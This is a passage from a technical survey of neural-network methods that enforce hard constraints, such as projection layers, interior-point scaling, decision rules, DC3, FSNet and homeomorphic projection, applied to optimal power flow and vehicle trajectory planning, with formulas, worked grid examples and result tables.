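Grontas and colleagues report that Πnet met both success conditions on the vast majority of test problems, but they show the results as a scatter plot and give no percentage. The conditions are loose for a power grid, since a violation of 0.001 per unit is ten times the tolerance in the specification for the small grid. DC3, the comparison method that corrects violations in small steps, took only 1.6 milliseconds on a large non-convex problem, but its violations and gaps were too large for practical use.

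Much of Πnet's speed comes from preparation. Before training, it rescales the rows and columns of the constraint matrix to similar magnitudes, and tunes $\sigma$ and the number of iterations. On the large non-convex problem, rescaling cut the tuned version's iterations from 350 to 50 and its time per batch from 1.89 to 0.28 seconds. Πnet also computes the matrix for the hyperplane projection only once if the coefficients stay fixed. If they change with the input, as the line-flow shares do when a line goes out of service, it must recompute the matrix, and the work grows with the cube of the problem size.

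### General solvers inside a network

A developer can also put a general optimisation solver inside the network and differentiate its solution. OptNet (Amos and Kolter, 2017) does this for quadratic programs, which include projection onto linear limits, and cvxpylayers (Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) does it for convex problems more generally. Both need little setup, and their answers are accurate to within the solver's tolerance.

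cvxpylayers is slower than Πnet's own projection step. Grontas and colleagues substituted it for that step on the non-convex problem with 100 variables. The average gap was 0.36 per cent with cvxpylayers and 0.35 per cent with Πnet, but 25 passes through the training data took about ten minutes with cvxpylayers, compared with 28 seconds for Πnet on an ordinary processor and 4 seconds on a graphics processor.

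The difference was larger on problems with second-order cone limits, which restrict the length of a vector, as the apparent power limit on a line does. On a batch of 1,024 large problems, cvxpylayers took 342 seconds and Πnet took 0.91 seconds. For a single problem of that size, however, calling the conventional solver SCS directly took a median of 10.7 milliseconds, slightly less than Πnet's 12.2 milliseconds.

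### Scaling towards an interior point

Other methods save time by returning a feasible answer that need not be the nearest one. RAYEN starts from a point $z_0$ strictly inside the feasible set. The network returns a step $v$ from that point, and a formula shortens the step if it would leave the set:

$$y = z_0 + \min\left(\lVert v \rVert, \tfrac{1}{\kappa}\right) \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $1/\kappa$ is the distance from $z_0$ to the boundary in the direction of $v$. For linear limits, computing this distance takes one division per limit. RAYEN also has formulas for convex quadratic limits, second-order cones and linear matrix inequalities. A linear matrix inequality requires that a matrix that depends linearly on the outputs has no negative eigenvalues, and engineers use such conditions to establish the stability of control systems. The answer satisfies every limit, apart from rounding,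 whatever the network's weights.

On the small grid, (70, 60, 50) is a suitable interior point, with 130 MW on the line. A step from there towards the balanced but overloaded dispatch (80, 75, 25) reaches the line limit 60 per cent of the way along, at (76, 69, 35). That dispatch costs 3,890 dollars an hour, about the same as the projected answer. For a small error close to the optimum, scaling costs more than projection. It changes the dispatch (100, 46, 34) to (98.1, 46.9, 35), which costs 3,669 dollars an hour. This is 0.5 per cent above the optimum, compared with 0.14 per cent for projection, because scaling moves the output of all three generators towards the interior point.

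Before training, RAYEN removes redundant limits and solves a convex problem to find the interior point. In the two trajectory problems of Tordesillas and colleagues, its answers had objective values 0.75 and 1.4 per cent above the optimum and violated none of the limits. In batches of 512, each answer took 0.7 and 4.9 microseconds, compared with 1.5 and 7.4 milliseconds for Gurobi.

In both problems the limits stayed fixed, and only the target and the weights in the cost changed. RAYEN requires fixed limits because its interior point is specific to one feasible set. In dispatch, however, every new demand changes the power balance, so (70, 60, 50) is infeasible whenever demand is not 180 MW.

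### Decision rules for a whole input region

Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025), in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, remove this restriction for linear limits. Instead of one interior point, they compute a rule that gives a feasible answer for every input in a stated region. For the small grid and demands $D$ from 100 to 200 MW, one such rule is

$$p_1 = 2.5 + 0.375D, \qquad p_2 = 15 + 0.25D, \qquad p_3 = 0.375D - 17.5$$

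The outputs always add up to $D$ and stay at least 2.5 MW within every limit. No rule can guarantee a larger margin, because at 200 MW the line and generator 3 have a combined margin of only 5 MW.

A linear program finds the linear rule that keeps the greatest distance from the limits. The rule must satisfy the limits for infinitely many inputs, but because it is linear, its distance to each limit is also a linear function of the input. If the region of possible inputs has flat sides, this distance is smallest at a corner, and linear programming duality turns the requirement into a finite number of constraints. If the coefficients of the limits also depend on the input, finding the rule requires a semidefinite program, which is harder to solve.

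When the proxy runs, an ordinary network, called the task network, predicts a good answer, and a formula moves that answer onto the equalities. The method then blends it with the safe answer from the rule:

$$y = (1 - \alpha)\, y_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, y_{\text{safe}}$$

It uses the smallest $\alpha$ that satisfies every inequality. An answer that is already feasible gives $\alpha = 0$ and stays as it is. For a demand of 180 MW, the rule above gives (70, 60, 50), so blending produces the same answers as scaling from that interior point.

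Constante Flores and colleagues tested the method on DC-OPF, with every demand free to vary within a range around its normal value.

| Buses | Demand range (%) | Average gap (%) | Largest gap (%) | Average gap of the rule alone (%) | Time (ms) | Gurobi (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | ±40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 31.15 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 30 | ±10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.20 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 57 | ±40 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 8.86 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
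| 118 | ±30 | 1.27 | 2.00 | 21.51 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| 200 | ±10 | 0.99 | 1.78 | 11.54 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

No answer violated a limit, and the construction guarantees this for every input in the region, including the extreme combinations of demand that random tests miss. The guarantee covers line limits and still holds after the task network is retrained. The method was slower than Gurobi on the three smaller grids and only about twice as fast on the two larger ones.

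The method works only if a linear rule can satisfy all the limits over the whole region. A grid can have a feasible answer for every input and still have no such rule, because the answer may have to change at a different rate once a new limit begins to bind. The developer then has to shrink the region or use a more flexible rule, which is harder to compute.

### A closed formula and its condition

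Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, give a formula that needs neither an interior point nor a search. It applies to linear limits $l \le Ay \le u$, where an equality has the same lower and upper limit:

$$y = y_{\text{raw}} + A^{+}\left[ \max(0, \; l - A y_{\text{raw}}) - \max(0, \; A y_{\text{raw}} - u) \right]$$

The brackets contain the correction for each row, and the pseudoinverse $A^{+}$ converts these corrections into changes in the outputs. The formula moves the value of each violated row exactly to its limit and leaves the others unchanged. The matrix $A$ and both limits may change with the input. Min and Azizan also prove that adding the formula does not reduce the range of feasible functions that a network can approximate.

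If the two rows are the power balance and the line limit, the prediction (70, 65, 15) becomes (70, 65, 45). The predicted line flow of 135 MW was within the limit, so it stays the same and generator 3 has to supply all 30 MW of the missing power. This dispatch costs 4,250 dollars an hour, 16 per cent above the optimum.

The formula requires the rows of $A$ to be linearly independent, so there can be no more rows than outputs. Dispatch breaks this condition because the generator limits take up one row per output and the power balance adds another. Leaving out the generator limits is unsafe because the prediction (70, 35, 15) would become (70, 35, 75), although generator 3 can produce only 60 MW.

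Where the condition holds, the formula works well. On a non-convex problem with 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, HardNet violated no constraints and reached an average objective of −14.10, compared with −14.28 for a conventional solver.

| Method | Limits allowed | Can the limits change with the input? | Preparation | Accuracy of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Πnet | Linear, second-order cone and some other convex limits | Yes | Rescaling and tuning | Equalities exact, inequalities approximate |
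| RAYEN | Linear, convex quadratic, second-order cone, linear matrix inequalities | No | Find an interior point | Exact |
| Decision rules | Linear | Yes, within the stated region | Solve a linear or semidefinite program | Exact within the region |
| HardNet | Linear, with no more rows than outputs | Yes | None | Exact |
| OptNet | Linear | Yes | None | Solver tolerance |
| cvxpylayers | General convex | Yes | Formulate the problem for the solver | Solver tolerance |

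"Exact" here means exact apart from rounding. For DC-OPF with hard line limits and changing demand, the choice is mainly between Πnet and decision rules. Decision rules give the stronger guarantee but require a suitable rule. Πnet can handle any demand that has a feasible answer, but the remaining violations need to be checked.

### Extensions from 2026

*LMI-Net* (2026) extends the approach of Πnet to linear matrix inequalities, using the same Douglas–Rachford iteration and implicit differentiation. Unlike RAYEN, it computes the projection iteratively, so its accuracy depends on the number of iterations.

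A projection onto linear limits has kinks where an ordinary derivative does not exist. *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026) defines a substitute derivative for this case and proves that Adam, a standard training algorithm, converges when it uses the substitute. Training may still converge to a poor solution.

*DisjunctiveNet* (2026) handles if-then rules, under which the allowed answers depend on the input. It describes these rules with convex constraints that a linear program can represent and places the resulting problem inside the network. A convex description of an either-or choice can allow answers that the original rule forbids. For example, if a generator must either be off or produce between 30 and 60 MW, the smallest convex set containing both options also contains 10 MW. Any method that projects onto that set must therefore still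 check its answer against the original rule.

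## Meeting the nonlinear limits of alternating-current grids

Projection works for DC-OPF because a convex feasible set has exactly one point nearest to each raw answer. The AC power-flow equations define a curved surface, which can have several nearest points. Suppose a lossless line with $B = 10$ must carry 500 MW, which is 5 per unit on a base of 100 MW, and the voltage magnitude is 1 at both ends. The equation $10\sin\theta = 5$ holds at angle differences of 30 and 150 degrees. A raw answer of 90 degrees is equally far from both, so it has two nearest feasible points.

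An angle limit of 60 degrees would rule out the second solution. But on a large grid, thousands of such equations interact with the limits, and a search for the nearest point can stop at one that is nearer than its neighbours but not the nearest overall. *ENFORCE* (2025), which presents a method for nonlinear equality constraints, notes that projection has a closed formula when the constraints are linear in the network's output. Otherwise, projection usually needs constrained optimisation or a root-finding method such as Newton's, which makes it slower and less stable. Most AC methods therefore look for a feasible point reasonably close to the network's answer, not necessarily the nearest one.

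### Predicting some variables and solving for the rest

In completion, the network predicts the inputs to a power flow calculation, which then solves the AC equations. These inputs are the voltage magnitude at every generator bus and the active output of every generator except the slack. A grid with $g$ generator buses therefore requires $2g-1$ predicted values, or 107 for the standard 118-bus grid, which has 54 generators. *DeepOPF* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this two-stage procedure for AC-OPF.

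Write $y$ for the predicted quantities, $z$ for the rest and $h(y,z)=0$ for the AC equations. Newton's method repeats

$$z_{k+1} = z_k - \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial z}\right)^{-1} h(y, z_k)$$

until the mismatch $h$ is negligible. Each round replaces the curved equations with their tangents at the current point and solves the resulting linear system.

For example, take a generator with voltage $V_1$ that supplies a 100 MW load over a lossless line with a reactance of $X = 0.4$ per unit. The load draws no reactive power. The AC equations then reduce to one equation for the voltage $V_2$ at the load:

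$$V_2^2 = \frac{V_1^2 \pm \sqrt{V_1^4 - 4X^2P^2}}{2}$$

If the network predicts $V_1 = 1$, the two solutions for the load voltage are 0.894 and 0.447. Grids operate at the higher one, and Newton's method normally finds it from a starting point near 1. The power balance now holds exactly at both buses, but if voltages have to stay between 0.95 and 1.05, the load voltage is 0.056 below the lower limit. If the load grows beyond 125 MW, the square root has no real value at this $V_1$, so the power flow has no solution.

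Completion satisfies the AC equations, assuming that a solution exists and that Newton's method reaches the right one. An operator can check this for each answer by computing the mismatch at every bus, but no simple test covers all demands in advance. Completion doesn't enforce the limits on load voltages, reactive power, line flows or the slack generator's output. Van Boven and Baker ran power flows from DC-OPF dispatches, and most of them broke at least one of these limits. A network trained on AC solutions should start closer to meeting them, but completion alone doesn't guarantee a better result.

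### DC3 and the cost of stopping early

DC3 (Deep Constraint Completion and Correction), the 2021 method that E2ELR outperformed on economic dispatch, adds a correction to completion. For AC-OPF, its gradient steps follow the power flow and reduce the violated inequalities $g \le 0$:

$$y \leftarrow y - \gamma\, \nabla_y \left\lVert \max\left(0, \; g(y, z(y))\right) \right\rVert^2$$

The gradient has to account for how the completed variables respond when the predicted ones change. The implicit function theorem gives this response as $-(\partial h/\partial z)^{-1}\,\partial h/\partial y$, which uses the same matrix as Newton's method. In the example, raising the generator voltage by 0.01 raises the load voltage by about 0.015.

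The table shows the correction with a step size of $\gamma = 0.1$ and a new power flow after every step.

| Correction steps | Generator voltage | Load voltage | Shortfall below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.894 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 1.017 | 0.919 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 1.026 | 0.931 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 1.036 | 0.946 | 0.004 |
| Limit | 1.039 | 0.950 | 0 |

The correction approaches the limit from outside, so it leaves a violation wherever it stops. Reducing the shortfall to 0.0001 takes about 14 steps. A larger step size is faster but can overshoot. With $\gamma = 1$, the first step would raise the generator voltage to 1.166, above the generator's limit of 1.05. DC3 itself moves the completed variables along the tangent of the equations, so each step can also reintroduce a small power imbalance where the surface is curved.

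Nguyen and Donti tested different step sizes for DC3's correction on convex problems with second-order cone constraints. At the default of $10^{-7}$, extra correction steps greatly increased the running time but barely reduced the violations. Step sizes of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$ reduced them substantially, while $10^{-2}$ made the correction diverge. On problems with non-convex constraints, Newton's method sometimes diverged during completion, and they left DC3 out of the comparison.

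DC3's results on AC-OPF get worse as the grid grows. Wizwand's *Optimal Power Flow (ACOPF) on ACOPF57 (test)* lists 94 per cent of DC3's answers as feasible on a 57-bus grid with 200 correction steps. For the 118-bus grid, Wizwand's *Optimal Power Flow (ACOPF) on ACOPF118 (test)* lists 43 per cent, with an average of 0.73 violated limits per case. There is no general proof that a given number of steps is enough. An operator can measure the violation left in each answer, but can't tell in advance which demands will need more steps.

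### FSNet and the descent on total violation

FSNet, by Nguyen and Donti, searches over all the output variables at once. It combines every violation in a single number:

$$\phi(y; x) = \lVert h(y; x) \rVert^2 + \lVert \max(0, \; g(y; x)) \rVert^2$$

This number is zero exactly when $y$ is feasible. Starting from the network's answer $y$, an optimisation routine lowers $\phi$ until it is close to zero, and the point $\hat{y}$ where it ends is the proxy's answer. The routine ignores cost, so the network has to learn starting points that lead to cheap feasible answers. Training therefore minimises

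$$f(\hat{y}; x) + \frac{\rho}{2} \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2$$

The second term steers the network's initial output towards the feasible set. In tests on convex problems, violations were near zero for every value of $\rho$, but raising $\rho$ from 0 to 50 made the finished proxy 1.3 to 1.7 times faster because the repair needed fewer iterations.

Training also needs to account for how the repaired answer changes when the network's answer changes. When Nguyen and Donti ignored this effect, the average optimality gaps on three kinds of convex problem were 14, 37 and 181 per cent. Differentiating through only the first 10 of up to 50 repair iterations reduced them to 0.015, 0.032 and 0.136 per cent. Constraint violations were tiny in both cases, so even a repair that removes every violation can't make up for a network that has learned to give it a poor starting point.

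The proof of convergence makes two assumptions about $\phi$. Its gradient must not change too abruptly, and it must satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \nabla \phi(y) \rVert^2 \ge \mu \left( \phi(y) - \phi^* \right)$$

for some $\mu > 0$, where $\phi^*$ is the smallest possible value of $\phi$. The slope can then vanish only where the violation is as small as it can be. Gradient descent with a small enough step size $\eta$ shrinks the excess $\phi - \phi^*$ by at least the factor $1 - \eta\mu$ in each iteration. If a feasible answer exists, $\phi^*$ is zero and the descent converges to feasibility.

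The AC equations can break this condition. The line that has to carry 500 MW, for example, has an angle limit of 60 degrees. A descent that computes in radians and starts at 150 degrees satisfies the flow equation at first but violates the angle limit. It stops at 148.8 degrees, because reducing the angle further would worsen the flow error more than it would ease the angle violation. At that point the flow is 18 MW too high and the angle is still 89 degrees above its limit. From any start between 0 and 90 degrees, the descent reaches the correct angle of 30 degrees. A well-trained network would almost certainly provide a start in this range, but the convergence proof no longer covers the problem.

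Nobody can practically verify the condition for every voltage on a large grid. Nguyen and Donti report that FSNet also performed well on problems that violate their assumptions, but the guarantee does not cover those problems. The proof also concerns gradient descent, whereas the AC-OPF tests used the faster Levenberg–Marquardt method. HardNet++ (2026), a nonlinear successor to the formula of Min and Azizan, relies on a related condition. Its iterative projection converges to the feasible set in the limit if the violated constraints are not degenerate, which roughly means that their gradients do not cancel out. With either method, the final answer still has to be checked, which takes only one evaluation of the constraints.

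For AC-OPF, FSNet's network predicts the voltage magnitude and angle at every bus. Nguyen and Donti used 8,000 training and 2,000 test cases on grids of 30 and 118 buses, and averaged the results over three training runs. On the 30-bus grid, the mean equality violation was 0.000018 and the largest was 0.0016. If these are per-unit powers on a base of 100 MW, the largest is 0.16 MW, or 16 times the 0.01 MW tolerance specified for the three-generator grid. The largest inequality violation was 0.0007. The gap averaged 0.8 per cent and was at most 3.6 per cent. On the 118-bus grid, the average gap was also below 1 per cent, and Nguyen and Donti describe the violations as numerically zero.

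### Homeomorphic projection and the search along a curve

Bisection can find a feasible answer without relying on the slope of the violation. Liang, Chen and Low (2024), in *Homeomorphic Projection to Ensure Neural-Network Solution Feasibility for Constrained Optimization*, learn to reshape a ball into the feasible set. The reshaping has to be a homeomorphism, a continuous one-to-one map with a continuous inverse. A point outside a ball is easy to bring back in, because it only has to move towards the centre.

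Let $\Phi$ be the learned map from the ball to the space of answers. An infeasible prediction $\tilde{y}$ corresponds to the point $\tilde{z} = \Phi^{-1}(\tilde{y})$, and the repaired answer is

$$\hat{y} = \Phi(\alpha^* \tilde{z}), \qquad \alpha^* = \sup\{\alpha \in [0,1] : \Phi(\alpha \tilde{z}) \text{ is feasible}\}$$

The method searches for $\alpha^*$ by bisection. It starts with $\alpha = 0$, the centre, which is known to be feasible, and $\alpha = 1$, the prediction, which is infeasible. Each step tests the midpoint between the two ends. If the midpoint is feasible, it replaces the feasible end; otherwise it replaces the infeasible end. After $k$ tests the ends are $2^{-k}$ apart, and the method returns the feasible one.

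In the example with the 100 MW load, generator voltages between 1.039 and 1.05 are feasible. With a single variable and a map that only shifts and scales, the centre could be 1.045. For a predicted voltage of 1, the search tests $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.25, and both fail. The third test, $\alpha = 0.125$, is feasible, with a generator voltage of 1.0394 and a load voltage just above 0.95. DC3's correction was still outside the limit after five steps.

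The map $\Phi$ is an invertible neural network. Some of its layers split their input into two parts, keep one unchanged, and use it to scale and shift the other. The inverse layer uses the unchanged part to undo the scaling and shift exactly. Training is also designed to keep the map's distortion low. Distortion is the largest factor by which the map stretches any distance, divided by the smallest. A map that turns a disc into an ellipse three times as long as it is wide has a distortion of at least 3. With low distortion, a short move in the ball is also a short move in the space of answers, so the repair should add little cost.

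The theory assumes that the feasible set is homeomorphic to a ball for every input. All convex sets with an interior meet this condition, as do some non-convex ones, but a set with a hole or separate pieces does not. The AC equations create a further difficulty because they confine feasible points to a surface, which has no interior. Liang and colleagues note that suitable equality constraints can be eliminated first. For AC-OPF this amounts to completion, so the method searches over the predicted quantities and must solve a power flow to test each candidate.

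An operator can't readily establish the shape of the feasible set on a large grid, and some small AC grids have disconnected feasible sets. However, the bisection needs only its centre, $\Phi(0)$, to satisfy every limit. It then always has a feasible answer to return, even when the learned map doesn't match the feasible set exactly. The operator can confirm that the centre is feasible for the current demand by running a power flow and checking the limits. If the set has several pieces, the repair may return an answer from an expensive piece, but the answer will still be feasible.

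In simulations that included AC-OPF, Liang and colleagues found that their method produced feasible solutions more often and ran faster than existing methods, with solutions of similar cost. They list DC3 as having no guarantee of feasibility or optimality. *Efficient Bisection Projection to Ensure Neural-Network Solution Feasibility* (Liang and Chen, 2025) extends the approach to any compact set with a non-empty interior, including sets with holes or several pieces. An operator who knows a safe dispatch for each demand could use the same bisection without a learned map, although following a straight path towards that dispatch may add more cost.

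### A learned direction with a bound on the violation

A proxy can also predict how to change the current settings instead of predicting the final ones. In the safe gradient flow, the generator settings $u$ move continuously in a direction that lowers the cost $f$ as fast as the limits allow. At each moment, the direction $d$ solves a small quadratic program:

$$\min_d \; \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert d + \nabla f(u) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla g_i(u)^\top d \le -\beta\, g_i(u) \;\; \text{for every limit } i$$

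Without the constraints, the answer would be the direction of steepest descent, $-\nabla f(u)$. The constraints slow the settings as they approach a limit. If the settings violate limit $i$, so that $g_i > 0$, the violation has to shrink at a rate of at least $\beta$. Therefore $g_i(t) \le e^{-\beta t} g_i(0)$, so settings that start within the limits stay within them.

Solving a quadratic program at every moment takes time, so researchers in 2025 trained a neural network to predict its solution. The method gets its voltages and currents from a power flow calculation or from live measurements. Measurements can replace the calculation because the voltages and currents in a real grid always obey the AC equations.

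A prediction error weakens the guarantee by an amount that a short calculation can bound. Suppose the predicted direction is never more than $\varepsilon$ from the true one, and the gradient of limit $i$ is never longer than $G_i$. The error can then speed up the growth of $g_i$ by at most $G_i\,\varepsilon$, so

$$\frac{dg_i}{dt} \le -\beta\, g_i + G_i\,\varepsilon \quad \Rightarrow \quad g_i(t) \le e^{-\beta t} g_i(0) + \frac{G_i\,\varepsilon}{\beta}\left(1 - e^{-\beta t}\right)$$

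In the long run, no violation exceeds $G_i\,\varepsilon/\beta$. If the developer tightens each limit by this margin, settings that start within the tightened limits never violate the true ones.

For the 100 MW load, $G$ is at most 1.5 for the load voltage as long as the generator voltage is at least 1. Suppose the network's errors are at most 0.001 per second and $\beta$ is 0.5 per second. The load voltage then needs a margin of 0.003, which raises its lower limit to 0.953. The generator voltage needs a margin of 0.002, which lowers its upper limit to 1.048. Generator voltages between 1.042 and 1.048 satisfy both limits. If the errors were five times as large, no generator voltage would satisfy both.

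As with the tightened limits of DeepOPF+, the weak point is $\varepsilon$, which needs a proved bound for every state the grid can reach. $G_i$ can also become very large when a grid is close to voltage collapse. In the example, it grows without limit as the generator voltage falls towards 0.894, the lowest value that can supply the load. A computer updates the settings in discrete steps instead of continuously, which adds an error that the margin has to cover. An operator could compute $G_i$ over a restricted range of voltages, but should still compare measured voltages and line flows with the true limits.

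### Restoring feasibility over 24 hours

Generators can change their output only gradually, so one hour's dispatch restricts the next. Suppose demand on the three-generator grid rises from 145 to 180 MW in an hour, and generator 3 can ramp up by at most 20 MW an hour. It has to reach 35 MW in the second hour, so it must already be producing 15 MW in the first, which costs 450 dollars more than getting that power from generator 2. Multi-period OPF therefore plans all the hours together.

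Rajaei, Arowolo and Cremer (2025), in *Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks for Multi-Period Optimal Power Flow*, trained a recurrent graph network to plan 24 hours at once. The network combines information from neighbouring buses and carries a summary of each hour to the next. A restoration layer then replaces its plan with the nearest one that meets total demand in every hour and stays within the ramping limits. The training loss is the prediction error plus 0.01 times the squared size of this correction.

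The demand data came from a year of hourly Dutch net load, scaled to grids of 118 and 1,354 buses. The table compares the neural network with and without the restoration layer.

| Buses | Method | Optimality gap (%) | Balance violation (%) | Ramping violation (%) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | Gurobi | – | – | – | 4.0 |
| 118 | Network alone | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 118 | Network with restoration | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.034 |
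| 1,354 | Gurobi | – | – | – | 220 |
| 1,354 | Network alone | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.010 |
| 1,354 | Network with restoration | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.041 |

The restoration layer eliminates both kinds of violation with almost no effect on cost. But the layer doesn't include voltages or line flows, so it can't enforce their limits. The reference solutions also come from a convex relaxation, which replaces the AC equations with looser cone constraints. These constraints allow every AC-feasible answer, but also some that violate the AC equations. A dispatch with no reported violations of either kind may therefore still fail a full power flow check.

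The generators' output limits may also need checking after the restoration. A sigmoid keeps each output in range beforehand, but the layer's constraints, as Rajaei and colleagues state them, cover only balance and ramping. On the three-generator grid, the prediction (98, 40, 33) is 9 MW short of a 180 MW demand. Adding 3 MW to each output gives (101, 43, 36), which puts generator 1 above its maximum of 100 MW. Including the output limits in the layer would prevent this and keep the problem convex.

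The test data may make the prediction task look easier than it is. Rajaei and colleagues drew random 24-hour sequences from the same year and split the data at random between training and testing. Unless they kept overlapping sequences on the same side of the split, some test hours also appeared in the training data. This overlap would affect the prediction error and the cost gap more than the restored constraints, because the layer enforces those constraints for any plan that has a feasible correction.

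### Run times with the repair included

All of these methods finish with a calculation that resembles a conventional solver, which raises the question of what the network contributes. MIT's *A faster problem-solving tool that guarantees feasibility* describes FSNet's repair step as a traditional solver built into the method. Chen and colleagues' framework for restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF comes even closer to a conventional solver. Its network learns to correct the generator outputs of a DC-OPF solution, and an optimisation model then turns the corrected outputs into an AC answer.

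Repair is easier than solving the full problem because it only has to find a feasible point near a good guess, and the network has already done most of the cost minimisation. Whether this saves enough time has to be measured, and the table gives the time for a single AC-OPF problem where available. The solver in the DC3 and FSNet rows is IPOPT, a widely used nonlinear optimisation program.

| Method | Buses | Solver (s) | Proxy with repair (s) | Speed-up | Remaining violations |
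|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC3 | 57 | 0.42 | 0.01 | about 40 | In 6% of cases |
| DC3 | 118 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 16 | In 57% of cases |
| FSNet | 30 | 0.026 | 0.008 | 3 | At most 0.0016 |
| FSNet | 118 | – | – | 11 | Near zero |
| Chen and colleagues, fast version | 118 and 9,241 | – | – | about 40 | About 0.0001 on average |

These speed-ups are far below the factor of 1,000 that IEEE Power & Energy Magazine gives for AC-OPF proxies. Rajaei and colleagues report much larger speed-ups, about 120 times on the 118-bus grid and 5,400 times on the 1,354-bus grid, but their repair leaves out the voltage and line limits. Even this simple repair made the proxy about four times slower than the network alone.

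FSNet's speed advantage over the solver is larger when it can repair many answers together. On 2,000 non-convex problems with 100 variables and quadratic limits, FSNet took 0.22 seconds as a batch and the solver took 217 seconds, so FSNet was about 1,000 times faster. When the same problems were solved one at a time, FSNet took 303 seconds and the solver took 11,169, so FSNet was 37 times faster. On simpler convex problems with linear limits, FSNet was 31 times faster than the solver in a batch but slower one at a time, taking 180 seconds to the solver's 140.

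Part of the advantage comes from hardware, since Nguyen and Donti ran FSNet on a graphics card and the solvers on a single server processor. Tolerance could also explain some of it, because FSNet accepts larger violations than a solver does by default. They tested this on the convex problems by relaxing the solver's tolerance to match. For problems with linear limits, the solver's batch time hardly changed, from 3.80 to 3.78 seconds. For problems with second-order cone limits solved one at a time, the solver's time fell by about half, from 3,702 to 1,896 seconds, but FSNet took 208 seconds. They did not report the same test for AC-OPF.

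An operator who needs one AC dispatch on a small grid gains little from a threefold speed-up, particularly as a conventional solver also checks its own answer. A warm start, in which the conventional solver starts from the neural network's prediction, may be the safer way to save time there. The speed-up matters more for a large study, where ten days of solving would take about 22 hours at the 11-fold speed-up FSNet achieved on the 118-bus grid.

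## Planning vehicle movements within physical limits and without collisions

Vehicle planning combines convex limits like those of DC-OPF with non-convex ones like those of AC-OPF. The limits on a single vehicle's motion are linear, so a projection layer can enforce them. The minimum distance between vehicles is a non-convex limit and needs other methods. A vehicle can also break a limit between checks, and it has to keep replanning as it moves.

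### The fleet experiment with Πnet

Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on a fleet of vehicles that move in a plane. With position $s$, velocity $v$, acceleration $a$ and time step $h$, the objective is

$$\min \; \sum_{i,t} \lVert a_i[t] \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,t} \psi(s_i[t]) - \nu\,\text{coverage}(s)$$

Every vehicle $i$ has to obey the linear equations of motion, get from its start to its goal, and keep within these limits:

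$$\underline{s} \le s_i[t] \le \bar{s}, \qquad \underline{v} \le v_i[t] \le \bar{v}, \qquad \underline{a} \le a_i[t] \le \bar{a}, \qquad \underline{j} \le \frac{a_i[t+1]-a_i[t]}{h} \le \bar{j}$$

The first term of the objective is effort, and the second favours some locations through a fixed landscape $\psi$ of hills and valleys. The third measures coverage on a grid of 16 by 16 pixels laid over the workspace. Each vehicle adds a bell-shaped bump of height 200 at its position, and every pixel is capped at 255. Two vehicles on the same pixel therefore count for 255 instead of 400, so the best path for one vehicle depends on where the others go.

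The network takes the starts and goals of the whole fleet and returns accelerations for every vehicle, which the equations of motion turn into velocities and positions. Πnet then projects each vehicle's trajectory separately. This gives the same result as projecting the whole fleet plan, because no limit involves two vehicles and the squared distance to the raw plan is a sum over vehicles. The joint objective still shapes the training, because its gradient passes back through all the projections to the network. Projecting separately also takes less computation. The matrix calculation that prepares a projection grows with the cube of the problem size, so preparing one for 15 vehicles together would take over 3,000 times as much computation as preparing one for a single vehicle.

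Grontas and colleagues ran fleets of 5 and 15 vehicles over 25 time steps. The largest of these runs had 3,030 variables, including Πnet's auxiliary variables. A separate test planned for only one vehicle but over 750 steps, with about 9,000 variables and constraints. The network in that test also received a 64-by-64-pixel map and had to find a path with low map values. Every map had a single bump in one of four places, so the maps were easy to read. The results for both tests are trajectory plots, without optimality gaps or numerical measures of constraint violation. They show that the method runs at this size, but not how good its plans are.

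The constraints did not include collision avoidance. If two vehicles have to swap places, the plan with the least effort sends both along the same straight line, and they collide halfway. That plan satisfies every limit in the problem. The coverage term discourages vehicles from sharing a pixel, but it is part of the objective, so other terms can outweigh it.

### Why keeping vehicles apart is harder

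A separation limit requires any two vehicles to be at least $d$ apart:

$$\lVert s_i[t] - s_j[t] \rVert \ge d$$

The limit that keeps two vehicles from colliding is non-convex, like the limit for avoiding an obstacle. One vehicle may pass the other on either side, but the average of those two paths can lead to a collision.

The separation limit also makes each vehicle's trajectory depend on the others'. If two vehicles are 1 m apart, either one can move a metre away, or each can move half a metre, so projecting their trajectories separately no longer works. Fifteen vehicles form 105 pairs, which makes 2,625 separation limits over 25 time steps.

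### Replacing the limit with a straight line

Grontas and colleagues suggest sequential convex approximation as a future extension of Πnet. The method starts from a plan that may contain collisions. For each pair of vehicles it takes the vector $\bar{r}$ from one to the other in that plan, and replaces the separation limit with

$$\frac{\bar{r}^\top}{\lVert \bar{r} \rVert}\,(s_i - s_j) \ge d$$

This limit is linear, so a convex solver or a projection can handle it. The left side is the separation along one fixed direction, which never exceeds the true distance, so a plan that satisfies the linear limit also satisfies the original limit. The planner solves the convex problem, computes new directions from the result, and repeats.

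The linear limit rules out some safe plans. If the first vehicle is 1 m east of the second and $d$ is 2 m, the first must move until it is at least 2 m east of the second. Passing 2 m to the north would also be safe, but the linear limit forbids it in that round. The starting plan therefore largely determines on which side the vehicles pass. If it puts both vehicles at the same point, as in the swap, $\bar{r}$ is zero and gives no direction.

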